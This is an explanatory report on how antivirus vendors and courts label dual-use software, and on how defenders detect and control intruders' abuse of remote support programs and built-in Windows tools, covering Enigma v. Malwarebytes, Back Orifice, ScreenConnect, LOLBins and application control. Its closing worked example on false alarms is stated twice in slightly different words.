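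The court's test was whether a label makes a specific claim that someone could prove false. In an earlier case about nutritional supplements, a guide's five-star ratings counted as opinions because somebody had to choose which criteria to count, while its "Medal of Achievement" counted as factual because a manufacturer earned it by meeting two conditions that anyone could check.

Judge Clifton, writing for the majority, treated "malicious" and "threat" as factual claims. When a company whose business is finding malware applies these words to a program, a customer will reasonably take them to mean that the program is malware, even though both words are vague in ordinary conversation. Clifton held that malware "necessarily implies" that someone created the software to gain unauthorized access for some nefarious purpose, which is either true or not. The whole panel agreed that "potentially unwanted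 program" was too vague to be a factual claim.

Judge Bumatay dissented on the other two words, "malicious" and "threat". He argued that they cover a spectrum, with no line that a court could use to check whether they were applied correctly. Enigma had cited a glossary from the standards agency NIST to show that "threat" has an accepted meaning, but Bumatay counted at least 20 definitions of the word in it. He also said that people will disagree about whether adware has a nefarious purpose when the user has clicked through its terms and conditions. Finally, he objected that Malwarebytes had called only Enigma's web addresses "malicious", never its programs, and argued that a website hosting malware is not itself malware, just as a criminal's home address is not a criminal.

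Clifton is surely right that calling a program malware can be false. If a vendor told the public that Notepad++ was built to steal passwords, that would be a factual error, not an opinion. But his definition of malware is less settled than he suggests, because it depends on the maker's intention, while Zeltser's depends on how an attacker uses the software.

For dual-use software, the choice of definition could decide the case. Under Clifton's definition, calling ScreenConnect itself "malicious" would be false, even for a copy that an intruder had installed, because ConnectWise did not write it for intruders. The label would be easier to defend if it clearly referred to the attack or to that copy's settings. Kaspersky's "RemoteAdmin" is also a factual label, but it is true of every copy. ESET's "potentially unsafe" sounds much more like an opinion. The judges did not consider any of these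 labels, so this analysis only extends their reasoning.

A mild name may not protect a vendor from liability if the rest of the warning is alarming. Answering Bumatay, the majority noted that Malwarebytes' default setting was to "treat detections as malware", including PUPs, and that Enigma's customers had written to ask why its programs were "being detected as malware". Bumatay replied that a vendor should not be liable for what another company's customers believe. The disagreement matters beyond this case because ThreatDown's standard workstation policy still treats PUPs as malware.

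Malwarebytes had told users that it sometimes relied on its own judgment, and Enigma complained that the criteria were subjective and vague. Bumatay used this complaint against Enigma, reasoning that a vague and subjective label is an opinion, which the law does not punish. Publishing precise criteria helps developers comply, but it may also make a vendor's mistakes easier to prove in court.

### The case since 2023

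The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court, where Malwarebytes asked for dismissal a third time. It argued that labels inside a product are not advertising, and that its website explained what they meant. Judge Davila of the Northern District of California denied the request in June 2024. Enigma had alleged that the labels appeared during a free trial, near a button marked "Upgrade Now", and he found that this could make them advertising for the paid version. Enigma also said that hundreds of its users had complained after seeing the labels and some had canceled orders. The judge left for later the question of whether the website's explanations cleared up any confusion.

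Three claims survived: false advertising, deceptive business practices under New York law, and interference with Enigma's business relations. Davila ordered Malwarebytes to answer them within 14 days. More than seven and a half years after Enigma sued, no court had decided whether its programs deserved any of the labels.

### Whether legal risk softens labels

Goldman predicted in *Terrible Ninth Circuit 230(c)(2) Ruling Will Make the Internet More Dangerous* that the 2019 decision would "paralyze" vendors' decision-making and expose them to more legal threats. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Restricts Immunity for Filtering Objectionable Content* similarly warned that companies might design their software to filter less. Goldman writes in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity* that he helped file a brief urging the Supreme Court to take the case, so he was not a neutral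 observer. Testing these forecasts would require comparing how vendors labeled the same kinds of software before and after 2019.

The risk of a lawsuit plausibly makes security vendors more lenient toward popular programs in particular, though this is an inference. The maker of a popular program can afford a long lawsuit, has more sales to lose and gets more complaints from confused customers, which it can use as evidence. The security vendor loses little by writing "potentially unwanted" instead of "malicious", since it can quarantine the program under either label. Lawsuits by advertising companies had already helped make cautious terms attractive in the 2000s. A milder label is often more accurate for dual-use software anyway, so its use doesn't prove that a vendor feared a lawsuit.

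Malwarebytes' own conduct is weak evidence either way. It began detecting SpyHunter 5 during the lawsuit, about two months after the program's release in June 2018. But the trial court had ruled in November 2017 that Malwarebytes was immune, so the company had little reason to hold back at the time.

Vendors also have a commercial reason to label too much. In *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, Goldman explains that a free trial that finds more threats will scare more people into buying the full version, and that flagging a competitor could in theory help even more. He still considers the 2024 order badly wrong. If he is right about the sales incentive, some legal risk may be a useful counterweight, at least when a vendor labels a rival's software. Courts may be more willing to impose that risk in such cases. Tushnet (2023), in *The fact/opinion divide*, observes that they seem more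 likely to find a checkable claim in a company's attacks on rivals than in its praise of itself.

Malwarebytes replies that its users can see the criteria and release a program from quarantine, but Enigma alleges that its programs went straight back into quarantine when users tried to restart them.

Consumer advocates have supported security vendors, but with limits. In the Zango case, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined McAfee and other security companies in a brief supporting Kaspersky. The Sunbelt Blog's *Zango v. Kaspersky*, from a security vendor that had also signed the brief, welcomed the ruling. The brief argued that the law should protect blocking only when the vendor acts in good faith, which was less protection than Kaspersky won. In one respect that limit would have gone further than the 2019 decision,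 since any software maker could have challenged the vendor's motives, whether or not the two were competitors.

Someone who labels software without selling a rival product runs less risk of a false advertising claim. Davila's order discusses a 2004 case in which New.Net sued Lavasoft, whose free program alerted users to software installed without their knowledge. That court compared the program to a magazine that reviews consumer goods and held that its labels were not commercial speech. A free public database such as OSV is more like that magazine than like a trial version with an upgrade button, so it would probably have a similar defense.

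## Remote support programs in the hands of intruders

Makers of remote-control programs were arguing with antivirus vendors about how their software should be labeled in the late 1990s, before adware became the usual subject of such disputes. The arguments began with Back Orifice, a program that a hacker group called the Cult of the Dead Cow announced in July 1998. Anyone who got it running on someone else's Windows computer could open and change files there, watch the screen and record what the user typed.

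### Back Orifice and NetBus

Sir Dystic, who wrote Back Orifice under that name, listed remote technical support among the program's main legitimate purposes in its announcement, Cult of the Dead Cow's *Running a Microsoft Operating System on a Network*. He also described it as "a backdoor that allows unauthorized users to execute privileged operations", according to InternetNews' *Panda Software Offering Remedy For Back Orifice Threat*. Panda, an antivirus company, added Back Orifice to its detections even though it was not a virus.

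Whether Back Orifice was a trojan depended on the definition. *Attitude Adjustment*, a 1999 IBM paper by Gordon and Chess, lists several. An early one required deliberate damage to the user's system, and Back Orifice did no damage until someone used it to cause some. A later one covered any program that does what the user expects but also does something the user would not approve of. The paper also reports two reasons for calling Back Orifice a trojan. It was designed to stay invisible to the user, and it came with tools for building it into legitimate programs, which would then install it while doing their usual job.

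Microsoft objected mostly to Back Orifice's stealth. Before the group released a second version, BO2K, Microsoft (1999) published an interview in which Jason Garms, one of its product managers, conceded that an attacker's control over the computer was "little different from what legitimate remote-control software can do". But he complained that Back Orifice hid itself and gave no warning during installation. Microsoft made the same distinction in a bulletin, which Schulte (1999) copied to a security mailing list in *PR from MS about BO2K*. The bulletin said that remote control software "is not malicious in and of itself" and that BO2K differed in its intended use and its stealth.

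Cult of the Dead Cow then read the manual for Systems Management Server, Microsoft's own product for administering company computers. According to the manual, an administrator could control an employee's computer without any visible or audible sign, and Microsoft had made the settings so flexible because customers' demands varied. The group pointed out that BO2K's stealth option was off by default. Its *Don't Worry Windows Users, Everything Will BO2K* called on Microsoft to recall Systems Management Server and on antivirus vendors to detect it.

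This was a good argument against treating a stealth option as proof of malice. It did not address the complaint about silent installation, and few administrators would need a tool to hide a support program inside a game. Sophos' *Back Orifice* acknowledged that many commercial programs offered similar control but still considered this one undesirable because of how its makers had implemented it.

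NetBus was a harder case because its name covered both a trojan and a commercial product. The Swedish programmer Carl-Fredrik Neikter wrote the original in 1998, and attackers sent it to people disguised with false icons. NetBus Pro, a rewritten version that went on sale in February 1999, showed an icon while running unless someone at the computer turned on the stealth feature. Antivirus vendors began detecting the Pro version immediately. RenderLab's *Netbus Freed Of More Shackles*, from a website that campaigned for the program, blamed the detections on an inaccurate security advisory and vendors' habit of copying one another. It also noted that Symantec and the owner of McAfee sold more expensive remote administration products, which hinted at a commercial motive. Enigma later raised much the same suspicion about Malwarebytes.

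The vendors gave in one at a time. Symantec and Panda stopped detecting NetBus Pro, WebTrends relabeled it a "Remote Admin Tool", and by May 2000 McAfee had also decided to stop scanning for it. The program's maker argued that antivirus products ignored many similar programs, and that NetBus Pro, at $15, cost less than a tenth as much as Symantec's pcAnywhere. The Register's *McAfee anti-virus enables employee monitoring* (2000) criticized McAfee's decision because customers would no longer learn that someone had put a hidden server on their computers.

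Vendors had in effect settled the dispute by continuing to detect the original NetBus but no longer detecting its commercial successor, which had most of the same functions. Kulakow (2001), in *NetBus 2.1, is it still a Trojan horse or an actual valid*, tested the successor at his workplace with the system administrators' permission. He emailed several departments a file described as the design program AutoCAD with "an additional feature called NetBus". About half of the recipients responded. He then picked one computer, recorded its user's keystrokes and microphone for a week, and learned that the user administered a critical system and went to lunch at noon every day. During a lunch break he took complete control of the computer, and nobody noticed. Kulakow had chosen departments that he thought knew little about computers, so other staff might have been more careful, but the antivirus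 software gave no warning.

Detecting such programs also harmed people who used them legitimately. RenderLab reported that a New Zealand hospital had dismissed two IT workers for testing NetBus Pro as an administration tool. In 2004, users of Radmin, a popular remote administration program, found that Norton AntiVirus was flagging it. Kruse, in *Norton AntiVirus 2005 treats Radmin as a Virus*, suggested that Symantec had reacted to a recent malware package that included Radmin's server program, and said that this did not justify a warning about the part that administrators run on their own machines. A year later, Tech for Nonprofits' *My Virus Checker Eats Your Remote Access Program* (2005) complained that Symantec's product was removing Radmin's files. The remedy was to exclude Radmin's folder from scanning. Some vendors adopted riskware labels, which let them report such programs without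 removing them.

### Why intruders use commercial programs

Intruders no longer need a program like Back Orifice. *RMM Abuse Is Up 277%*, by Huntress, a company that monitors its customers' computers for intrusions, explains that intruders who write their own malware also have to build and maintain the system that controls it. A commercial RMM program spares them this work. Its installer has a valid signature from a known company, it often connects through that company's servers, and it gives the intruder full control of the computer. Employees are used to IT staff asking to connect remotely, so the request doesn't seem strange.

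These programs also give an intruder persistence, or access that lasts beyond the first visit. In one case Huntress describes, a user fell for a ScreenConnect lure in February and the attacker did not sign in until July. The attacker then got into the user's browser, set up inbox rules and sent spam from the account. Intruders often install several programs so that they still have access if someone removes one. *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in that looks like business* (Markovic, 2026) describes a fake service agreement that installed Tiflux, which the intruder used to add UltraVNC, Splashtop and ScreenConnect. *Phishing Abuses RMM Tools for Persistent Access* (Raghavan, Kannan and Chakri, 2026) reports the same approach in campaigns that installed MSP360 and used it to install ScreenConnect.

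Criminals who don't want to set up remote support software themselves can rent it. *Goodbye Loaders, Hello RMM* (Villadsen and Larson, 2025), a paper by two researchers at the email security company Proofpoint, lists monthly prices on criminal forums from $250 for a cloud account to $6,000 for a privately hosted server with several users.

In January 2023, CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, and two partners warned about the practice in *Protecting Against Malicious Use of Remote Monitoring and Management Software*, which describes a campaign against federal employees that had begun by June 2022. Emails that seemed to come from a help desk led the employees to download ScreenConnect or AnyDesk. The criminals connected, persuaded the victim to log in to a bank account, and changed the figures on the screen to show too large a refund. They then asked for the difference back. CISA found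 signs of the campaign on two agencies' networks by reviewing past records from a government intrusion detection system, and then found related activity on many other networks.

The criminals used portable copies, which run without installation or an administrator's permission, so an agency that stopped its staff from installing software could still fall victim. CISA also warned that RMM programs generally do not trigger antivirus software, which is to be expected from the settings described earlier.

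### How often attackers use them

In 2022, the criminals in CISA's case used an email or a phone call to get an RMM program onto a computer they had not yet broken into. Many other intruders installed one only after breaking in by other means. Proofpoint's *Remote Monitoring and Management (RMM) Tooling Increasingly an Attacker’s First Choice* reports that RMM programs became much more common as first-stage payloads (the first software that reaches the victim) from mid-2024, mainly because of ScreenConnect.

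Huntress (2026) used a broader measure, incidents in which attackers used RMM software at any stage, and reported a 277% increase in 2025. According to Channel Dive, these made up a quarter of all incidents, up from 7% in 2024. Increasing 7% by 277% gives about 26%, so the 277% figure seems to describe growth in that share rather than in the number of attacks.

| Source | What it counts | Sample | Result |
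|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | Email campaigns that deliver an RMM program directly | Campaigns its researchers analyzed, 2022 to 2024 | Rising from mid-2024 |
| Channel Dive, on Huntress | All observed incidents in 2025 | More than 230,000 customers | A quarter, up from 7% |
| Markovic, on Huntress | Endpoint-related incidents, January to March 2026 | Huntress's recorded incidents | 45% |
| Huntress | Incidents that its Tactical Response team investigates, 2026 | That team's cases | Almost 40% |

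The 45% covers only incidents on computers and similar devices. It leaves out attacks on online accounts, which Huntress also monitors. According to IT Security Guru (2026), Huntress's annual report drew on 4.6 million devices and 9.4 million identities. Excluding account attacks raises the RMM share even if nothing else changes, so the table doesn't show that RMM abuse nearly doubled between 2025 and early 2026. Huntress also has a commercial interest in the figures because it sells a product that blocks unapproved RMM programs, but its customers' incidents are still better evidence than a survey would be.

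Proofpoint's numbers have different problems. It defines a campaign as related activity within a limited time, so a campaign with a handful of emails counts as much as one with tens of thousands. Villadsen and Larson point out that Proofpoint introduced new detections for RMM programs in 2024, which may be why it saw more of them afterward. In March 2025, Proofpoint noted that the total number of RMM emails was still lower than the number earlier malware campaigns had sent.

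Even so, the change looks real, because Proofpoint saw a busy criminal group it calls TA583 switch tools. The group mostly sent the remote access trojan AsyncRAT until mid-2024 and has mainly sent ScreenConnect since. Other groups' reasons are less certain. Proofpoint suggests that police action against malware networks in Operation Endgame left criminals short of their usual tools, but it doesn't attribute many of the RMM campaigns to any known group. The attacks are also widespread. The Hacker News' *US Becomes Top Target in RMM Phishing Campaign Spanning 46 Countries* (2026) describes one campaign that used fake documents to install RMM programs, with 45% of its activity in the United States.

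### The signed ScreenConnect installers of 2025

In March 2025, G DATA's analysts began to see a new wave of ScreenConnect installers disguised as Zoom, Adobe updates, Social Security statements and other things. All of them had ConnectWise's valid signature, although attackers had chosen their settings.

The signature stayed valid because ConnectWise kept the settings in a part of the file that the signature does not protect, in fields that usually hold a timestamp and that a publisher can fill in after signing. Go and Hahn explain that other companies use these fields too, and that some installers record there which advertising campaign led to the download. That is harmless because, unlike ConnectWise's settings, this record doesn't affect what the program does.

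The installers passed antivirus products' signature checks, which helps explain why so few products detected them at first. Besides their detection rule for hidden connections, Go and Hahn recommended checking the settings for fake titles, icons and background pictures. These disguises are probably better evidence of misuse than a hidden connection, because a company may have a reason to keep its support program out of sight but is unlikely to have one for making it look like Google Chrome in the middle of a Windows update.

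ConnectWise's explanation changed somewhat over the summer. In June, The Hacker News (2025) quoted the company as saying that a third-party researcher had raised concerns about how earlier versions handled settings. In August, ConnectWise's *ScreenConnect Certificate Updates* (2025) described the matter as part of an industry-wide tightening of standards and stressed that nobody had found a vulnerability in the code. Go and Hahn called the design "clearly dangerous". Both descriptions can be true, because the software worked as ConnectWise intended, and that allowed strangers to disguise it while it still carried ConnectWise's signature.

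ConnectWise says that a certificate authority, a company that issues and can cancel signing certificates, revoked one of ConnectWise's certificates on June 3. Three days later, ConnectWise received confirmation that its way of storing settings no longer met the required standards. Cybersecurity Help's *ConnectWise rotates digital certificates due to security risks* reports that the authority, DigiCert, first planned to revoke the current certificates on June 10. Help Net Security's *Connectwise is rotating code signing certificates. What happened?* explained that customers who ran ScreenConnect on their own servers had to update every copy before June 13 or risk disruption. Go and Hahn noticed on June 17 that the certificate on their samples was no longer valid.

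ConnectWise moved the settings into separate files between June 14 and 21 and restricted some of the customization. By July 7, customers with their own servers also had to sign the programs they gave to users. This helps analysts because the signature on such a copy should now identify the customer, not just ConnectWise, but it doesn't guarantee that the customer is honest. Microsoft's *Signed malware impersonating workplace apps deploys RMM backdoors* (2026) describes campaigns in which attackers signed malware that installed RMM programs. They used an extended validation certificate issued to a company called TrustConnect Software. Issuers are supposed to check the buyer's identity with particular care before granting this kind of certificate.

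Intruders kept using ScreenConnect under its new certificates. MalwareBazaar listed 446 malware samples under a ConnectWise certificate valid from 2022 to 2025, and at least 24 under one that became valid in February 2026. These counts include only files researchers chose to upload and cover periods of very different lengths, so they cannot show whether the changes reduced abuse.

### Controls and what they cost

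CISA and Proofpoint advise organizations to approve specific remote access programs and block the rest. An approved list is probably the strongest control, because it records which programs the organization allows, and a security vendor can't know that. Someone has to find out what employees and outside suppliers already use and keep the list up to date. The list also inconveniences some legitimate users. A supplier who normally connects with a different program can't fix a problem until someone approves that program, and the delay matters most when the problem is urgent.

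A list that gives only a program's name has the same weakness as an antivirus exclusion. Huntress warns that an approved copy and an intruder's copy use the same installer and folder, and may connect to the same vendor's servers. Its own blocking product therefore also tries to stop attackers' copies of approved programs. The list must also specify the company's account or server. CISA adds that the block must cover portable copies, and that organizations should allow approved programs only through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into the company's network. An employee at home whose VPN has stopped working could not then get remote help to fix it.

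To block everything else, the organization needs to know what counts as a remote access program. LOLRMM, an open-source catalog of these programs, had nearly 300 entries by mid-2025, according to Villadsen and Larson. It's useful for searching the organization's computers, and Proofpoint uses it to write detections. But an entry in LOLRMM means only that attackers could abuse a program. An organization that blocked the entire catalog would also block the program its own help desk uses, and criminals can still look for one that isn't listed. Villadsen and Larson found them moving toward less familiar products such as Fleetdeck and Bluetrait.

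An organization that doesn't want to block remote support programs can choose to receive alerts about them instead. Some of Proofpoint's network rules report RMM traffic without stopping it, to avoid interrupting legitimate support. Security staff then have to find out where each program came from. They can't tell from how it arrived, because many IT departments email support links to employees, just as attackers do.

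Proofpoint's email products judge RMM programs by their configuration and how they arrive. They open a suspicious file in an isolated test environment, identify any RMM program, extract its settings, and classify it as malicious if the settings, the email or the chain of downloads matches known attacks. With NetSupport, another remote-control program, the license alone can raise suspicion. Proofpoint found the licensee name "XMLCTL" in fake browser updates and again in emails from a group that targets Ukraine. The name is good evidence that a copy doesn't belong to a help desk, but it doesn't reliably identify the attacker, because two unrelated groups may have obtained the same cracked copy.

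This has little effect on legitimate users, since their copies have different settings and arrive in different ways. It helps less against an attacker who uses a new server and a convincing email. An antivirus program on the victim's computer may also never scan the email, which leaves it with less evidence. Proofpoint does not publish the rules that examine the chain of downloads, because attackers would learn how to avoid them, so outsiders can't measure how often the rules are wrong.

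Revoking a certificate is far too broad a way to stop individual intruders, because it affects every copy signed with that certificate, including those of customers who did nothing wrong. In ConnectWise's case, customers had only days to update, and those with their own servers now have to arrange their own signing. Revocation still has some value in putting pressure on the maker, since ConnectWise redesigned its installer within three weeks of losing a certificate.

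The maker could also stop intruders earlier, when they open an account. Villadsen and Larson note that criminals can register for cloud services directly with RMM vendors, and free trials presumably make this easier. A maker could verify a new customer's identity, delay the first connection, or keep trial accounts from changing the program's name and icon. The first two measures would make a small support business wait before helping its first client, and it might choose a less strict competitor. ConnectWise has expanded its monitoring for suspicious activity, which burdens new customers less but may detect intruders only after they have started using the program.

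Account checks would not affect copies that criminals host themselves. AnyDesk's fraud team traced several call centers in Kolkata to cracked ScreenConnect servers that someone was renting out under different web addresses. The team worked with Netcraft, which gets criminal sites taken offline, to remove those addresses. According to Huntress, every call center that depended on the servers was disrupted for days.

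## System tools that cannot simply be blocked

An organization can approve one remote support program and block the others, but the tools that come with Windows are already installed, and administrators, installers and Windows itself rely on them. Security researchers call it "living off the land" when an intruder uses these tools instead of bringing malware. A living-off-the-land binary, or LOLBin, is a trusted program file, usually shipped with the operating system, that attackers misuse.

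### A download utility and a scripting shell

BITSAdmin, a command-line program from Microsoft, manages file transfers that Windows carries out in the background. An administrator might use it to fetch a large update overnight, and an intruder can use it to fetch malware. The program does the same thing in both cases, with only a different web address and file.

PowerShell lets people control a computer by typing commands or by running scripts, which are saved lists of commands. *Living off the Land*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, notes that IT staff often use PowerShell legitimately. An administrator can run one script to change a setting on a thousand computers, while an intruder with the same permissions can use PowerShell to search those computers for documents worth stealing.

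Microsoft has released tools like these for decades. According to SANS, a security training organization, they let administrators run scripts, change settings, install programs and download files. The tools carry Microsoft's signature, so checking who published them doesn't help detect misuse.

Deleting BITSAdmin would break any script that calls it and would hardly hinder an intruder, since PowerShell can download files too. Deleting PowerShell would do more damage. Some business programs use it to configure Windows, and even Microsoft's *Essential Eight application control*, a guide to blocking unapproved software, has administrators deploy a PowerShell script. An antivirus vendor that added either program to its malware list would cause this damage on all its customers' computers at once.

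### How much malware uses system tools

To measure the practice, Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues collected 31.8 million Windows program files, most of them malware, for *Survivalism* (2021). For about 16 million of these, they obtained VirusTotal's reports on what the file did in an isolated test environment. They counted a file as living off the land if it started at least one system tool or similar signed administration tool, excluding launches caused by the test environment itself.

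On average, 9.41% of ordinary malware met this definition, ranging from 5.42% to 12.72% across the collections. The share was 2.05% for legitimate programs and 26.26% for malware from advanced persistent threats (APTs), skilled groups, often working for governments, that try to stay in a network for a long time. Most malware families rarely used system tools, but a few nearly always did.

Many of the tools were ordinary. The most common one in the APT samples was Ping, which checks whether another computer responds. Malware often used it as a timer, making the computer ping itself a few times to delay the next step.

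The researchers also tested ten popular antivirus products on Windows 10. They used six system tools to start a program (the payload) that gave them remote control of the machine, and the products detected 4 of the 60 attempts. The researchers told the vendors how each attempt worked and repeated the test nine months later, when the products detected 25 of the 60. But when the researchers changed the payload and kept the system tool's command the same, 19 of those 25 attempts succeeded. Most of the improvement had evidently come from recognizing the researchers' payloads, not the misuse of the tools. Some vendors replied that rules against the misuse would cause too many false alarms. The data partly supports them, because malware and legitimate programs both used system tools most often to run other code.

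These figures may not describe today's malware, because the researchers gathered one of their main collections in December 2019. They also studied only what malware does automatically, which leaves out intruders who type the commands themselves. The true share was probably higher even then, because some malware stays inactive when it detects a test environment.

### Catalogs of abused software

Researchers maintain public catalogs of legitimate programs that attackers could use, to help defenders identify them. The best-known catalog of Windows tools is LOLBAS, short for Living Off The Land Binaries and Scripts. To be listed, a file must be signed by Microsoft and either come with Windows or be a download from Microsoft. It must also have "unexpected" functionality, because LOLBAS doesn't cover intended uses unless they bypass application control, which is software that lets only approved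 programs run. The functionality must be useful to an APT (advanced persistent threat) group or to a red team, which attacks an organization with its permission to test its defenses.

A LOLBAS entry, like one in LOLRMM, the catalog of remote access programs, describes a tool but does not classify it as malicious. The LOLBAS project's entry for Aspnet_Compiler.exe, a tool for preparing web applications, lists a command, its use to an attacker, the privileges it needs and the versions of Windows it works on. As Barr-Smith and colleagues point out, system administrators use many of the listed tools every day.

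A program that isn't in LOLBAS can be just as useful to an attacker. Unexpected functions accounted for less than 2% of the LOLBin use that Barr-Smith and colleagues measured, so malware mostly used Windows tools for the jobs Microsoft built them to do. The researchers contributed an entry for Netsh, a tool for changing network settings, because it can also load other code, but the malware in their data used it only to change the firewall, one of its normal functions. LOLBAS is therefore much more useful for showing defenders functions they might not expect than for showing what attackers usually do.

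A separate catalog, LOLDrivers, covers drivers, the software that lets Windows work with hardware. Many drivers run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an attacker who controls one can disable security products. LOLDrivers' *About Living Off The Land Drivers* describes the project as a list of drivers that attackers have abused to get around security controls. Some are legitimate products with a security flaw, and attackers install them on the victim's machine to exploit that flaw. The catalog may also help attackers choose a driver. Check Point Research's *Breaking Boundaries* observes that projects such as LOLDrivers, though intended for defense, have made vulnerable drivers much more popular.

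Flawed drivers are easier to block than PowerShell, because the maker can release a fixed version and Microsoft can then block the flawed one. Microsoft's driver blocklist has been on by default since the 2022 update of Windows 11. It covers drivers with known flaws, malicious drivers, and drivers that aren't malicious but get around Windows security in a way an attacker could exploit. Microsoft often delays a block while the maker moves its users to a fixed version, because blocking a driver can stop a device from working or, in rare cases, crash the computer.

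The list has had practical problems too. The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for three years* reports that the researcher Will Dormann found driver rules from December 2019 on a fully patched Windows 10 system. Microsoft now updates the list with each major Windows release and offers newer versions as optional updates, but according to a 2025 advisory in the vulnerability database GCVE, the blocklist does not adequately block drivers with known flaws.

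ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' techniques published by the US nonprofit MITRE, also lists the software attackers use. The list includes operating system utilities, so BITSAdmin appears directly above the ransomware Black Basta. ATT&CK separates "tools" from "malware" by the maker's intention. MITRE's *Tool* says that attackers can use a tool maliciously but that, unlike malware, it was not made for that purpose. The example is PsExec, a Microsoft program that administrators use to run commands on other computers.

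Software labeled a "tool" can still be harmful. Glexia's published copy of the ATT&CK data labels Emotet, which installs other malware, as malware, and Empire, a framework for controlling computers after a break-in, as a tool. From either label, an analyst can learn that somebody has publicly linked the software to attackers' techniques, but not who installed the copy on a particular computer.

### Letting only approved programs run

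Antivirus software blocks programs that the vendor considers bad, whereas application control blocks every program that the organization hasn't approved. Microsoft's main product for this is App Control for Business, formerly Windows Defender Application Control. Microsoft describes four checks, in this order:

1. If a rule denies the file, Windows blocks it.
2. If a rule allows the file, it runs.
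3. If the organization's approved installation system put the file there, it runs.
4. If Microsoft's reputation service considers the file trustworthy, it runs.

Administrators can switch off the last two checks. Windows blocks a file that passes none of the checks in use.

A rule can identify a file by its hash, its publisher's signature or its folder. Administrators need a new hash rule for every update, but publisher rules keep working, and Microsoft recommends them where possible. A folder rule is safe only if ordinary users can't add their own programs to the folder.

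Administrators normally begin in audit mode, which logs programs without blocking them. In Microsoft's example, the log shows employees using the media player VLC and three programs for connecting to other computers or transferring files. Employees will lose these programs if administrators start blocking without approving them. Administrators also have to keep approving programs after blocking starts, since people keep needing new software, and Microsoft advises having a help desk or another way to deal with programs that won't open.

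LOLBins are a weak point of this approach. A common starting policy allows everything with Microsoft's signature, which includes most of the tools in LOLBAS. *Signed, Trusted, Abused*, a blog post from the vendor App Control, explains that Microsoft makes up for this by publishing recommended block rules, which deny specific programs that an attacker could use to get around application control. The version reproduced in BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022) recommended blocking each program "unless specifically required". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Microsoft recommended block rules* (2019) similarly advised administrators to test the rules and apply them to programs they weren't using. The list includes wsl.exe, which opens a Linux environment inside Windows. Blocking it would affect many programmers but few office workers.

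Block rules are much weaker without an approved list. An attacker can alter a copy of a blocked program so that the rule no longer matches it. The change breaks Microsoft's signature, so a strict approved list would still stop the altered copy. Australia's Essential Eight, a set of government security recommendations, requires application control, which lets only approved programs run, on workstations at all three levels, but requires Microsoft's block rules only at the upper two.

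BornCity's list includes neither PowerShell nor BITSAdmin. PowerShell can be restricted without being blocked entirely. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Windows Defender application control* explains that application control policies put PowerShell into Constrained Language mode, where scripts that the organization hasn't approved can use only part of the language. Administrators can keep using PowerShell, but an intruder loses many of its more powerful functions.

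AppLocker, Microsoft's older application control product, lets administrators assign a rule to a particular user or group. Microsoft gives the example of a rule that allows every Windows program except the Registry Editor. With such rules, a company could let its IT staff use a tool and block it for everyone else. This would not stop an intruder who took over an IT employee's account. Microsoft also warns in *Security considerations for AppLocker* that AppLocker does not control what a program does after it starts.

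### Blocking particular actions

Attack surface reduction rules block actions that malware often performs, even when a legitimate program performs them. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference* lists 19 rules, each with its own setting. The modes include audit, warn and block. In warn mode, Defender stops the action but lets the user unblock it for 24 hours, which block mode does not allow.

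One rule prevents Word, Excel and other Office programs from starting any other program. It works against a common attack in which a document contains a small program that opens PowerShell and downloads malware. Few people need Word to start PowerShell, so the rule disrupts little work in most offices. But Microsoft acknowledges that some business applications start other programs this way for good reasons, such as changing a Windows setting.

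A rule against starting programs through PsExec or Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI) causes more trouble. Administrators use WMI to query and control Windows computers remotely, and intruders use it to spread through a network. Microsoft's Configuration Manager, which companies use to manage their computers, also depends on WMI, and a benchmark that Tenable reproduces warns that the rule is incompatible with it. The benchmark recommends running the rule in audit mode, although block mode also complies.

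False alarms matter less when a block doesn't interrupt anyone's work. Another rule protects the part of Windows that checks passwords, because attackers read its memory to steal them. Many legitimate programs request more access to this memory than they need, and when Defender blocks the request, they can often request less and continue working. According to Microsoft, the rule produces many audit records, almost all of which are safe to ignore in block mode. Microsoft tells administrators they can skip the audit stage and start blocking on a small group of computers, though it lists one incompatible program, which synchronizes passwords.

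This is one of three rules that Microsoft recommends for everyone, and CISA agrees that organizations can typically use them with little effect on their work. Microsoft wants administrators to test most of the others in audit mode first.

### Judging a tool by its context

Some uses of a system tool are suspicious without being clear enough to block. EDR products can report these to security staff, who then decide what to do. The products' rules can combine several facts about one event:

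- **Parent process.** This is the program that started the tool. An administrator's PowerShell window usually starts from the desktop or a management program, and PowerShell started by Word is more suspicious.
- **Command line.** The instructions given to the tool show, for example, whether PowerShell is listing files or downloading a program from an unfamiliar address.
- **User.** A system administrator may use PowerShell all day, while someone in accounting may never have opened it.
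- **Timing.** Activity at 3 a.m. may be unusual, and so may its place in a sequence, such as a command prompt that opens right after a remote help session.

The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security researchers' notes, applies two of these tests. It considers many tools potentially dangerous if an abnormal process or a regular user starts them, and advises administrators to track their use.

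Each fact can have an innocent explanation, so rules used in practice contain exceptions. One Cisco rule covers MSBuild, a Microsoft program that turns source code into software. It reports unfamiliar commands that run under MSBuild but ignores the compiler and programs in Visual Studio's folders, which a programmer would expect to run there. Cisco says it added similar exceptions to another rule to reduce false positives. Such exceptions keep programmers' ordinary work from setting off alerts all day, but an intruder whose activity fits one will avoid the alert.

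A security team can also compare activity with a baseline, a record of what is normal for a particular computer or group of employees. *Living Off the Land as a Defender* (Store, 2023) proposes flexible baselines because organizations rarely block built-in tools and find them hard to monitor. Baselines suit this problem because PowerShell can be routine on one computer and very unusual on another. The team needs to update them as work changes, for example when an organization adopts AI agents, which run commands as part of their ordinary work. If an intruder is already active when the team records the baseline, the intruder's activity may look normal too.

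### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose people and programs in a large company use a system tool legitimately 50,000 times a day, and intruders use it 5 times. A rule detects 99% of the malicious uses and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones.

Suppose a system tool is run 50,000 times a day for legitimate work and 5 times in attacks, and a detection rule flags 0.1% of the legitimate runs and 99% of the malicious ones. The rule would produce 50 false alarms and about 5 true alerts a day, so only about 9% of its alerts would be real. Catching every attack would barely change that share, because the 50 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce them to 5 a day, and about half the alerts would then be real.

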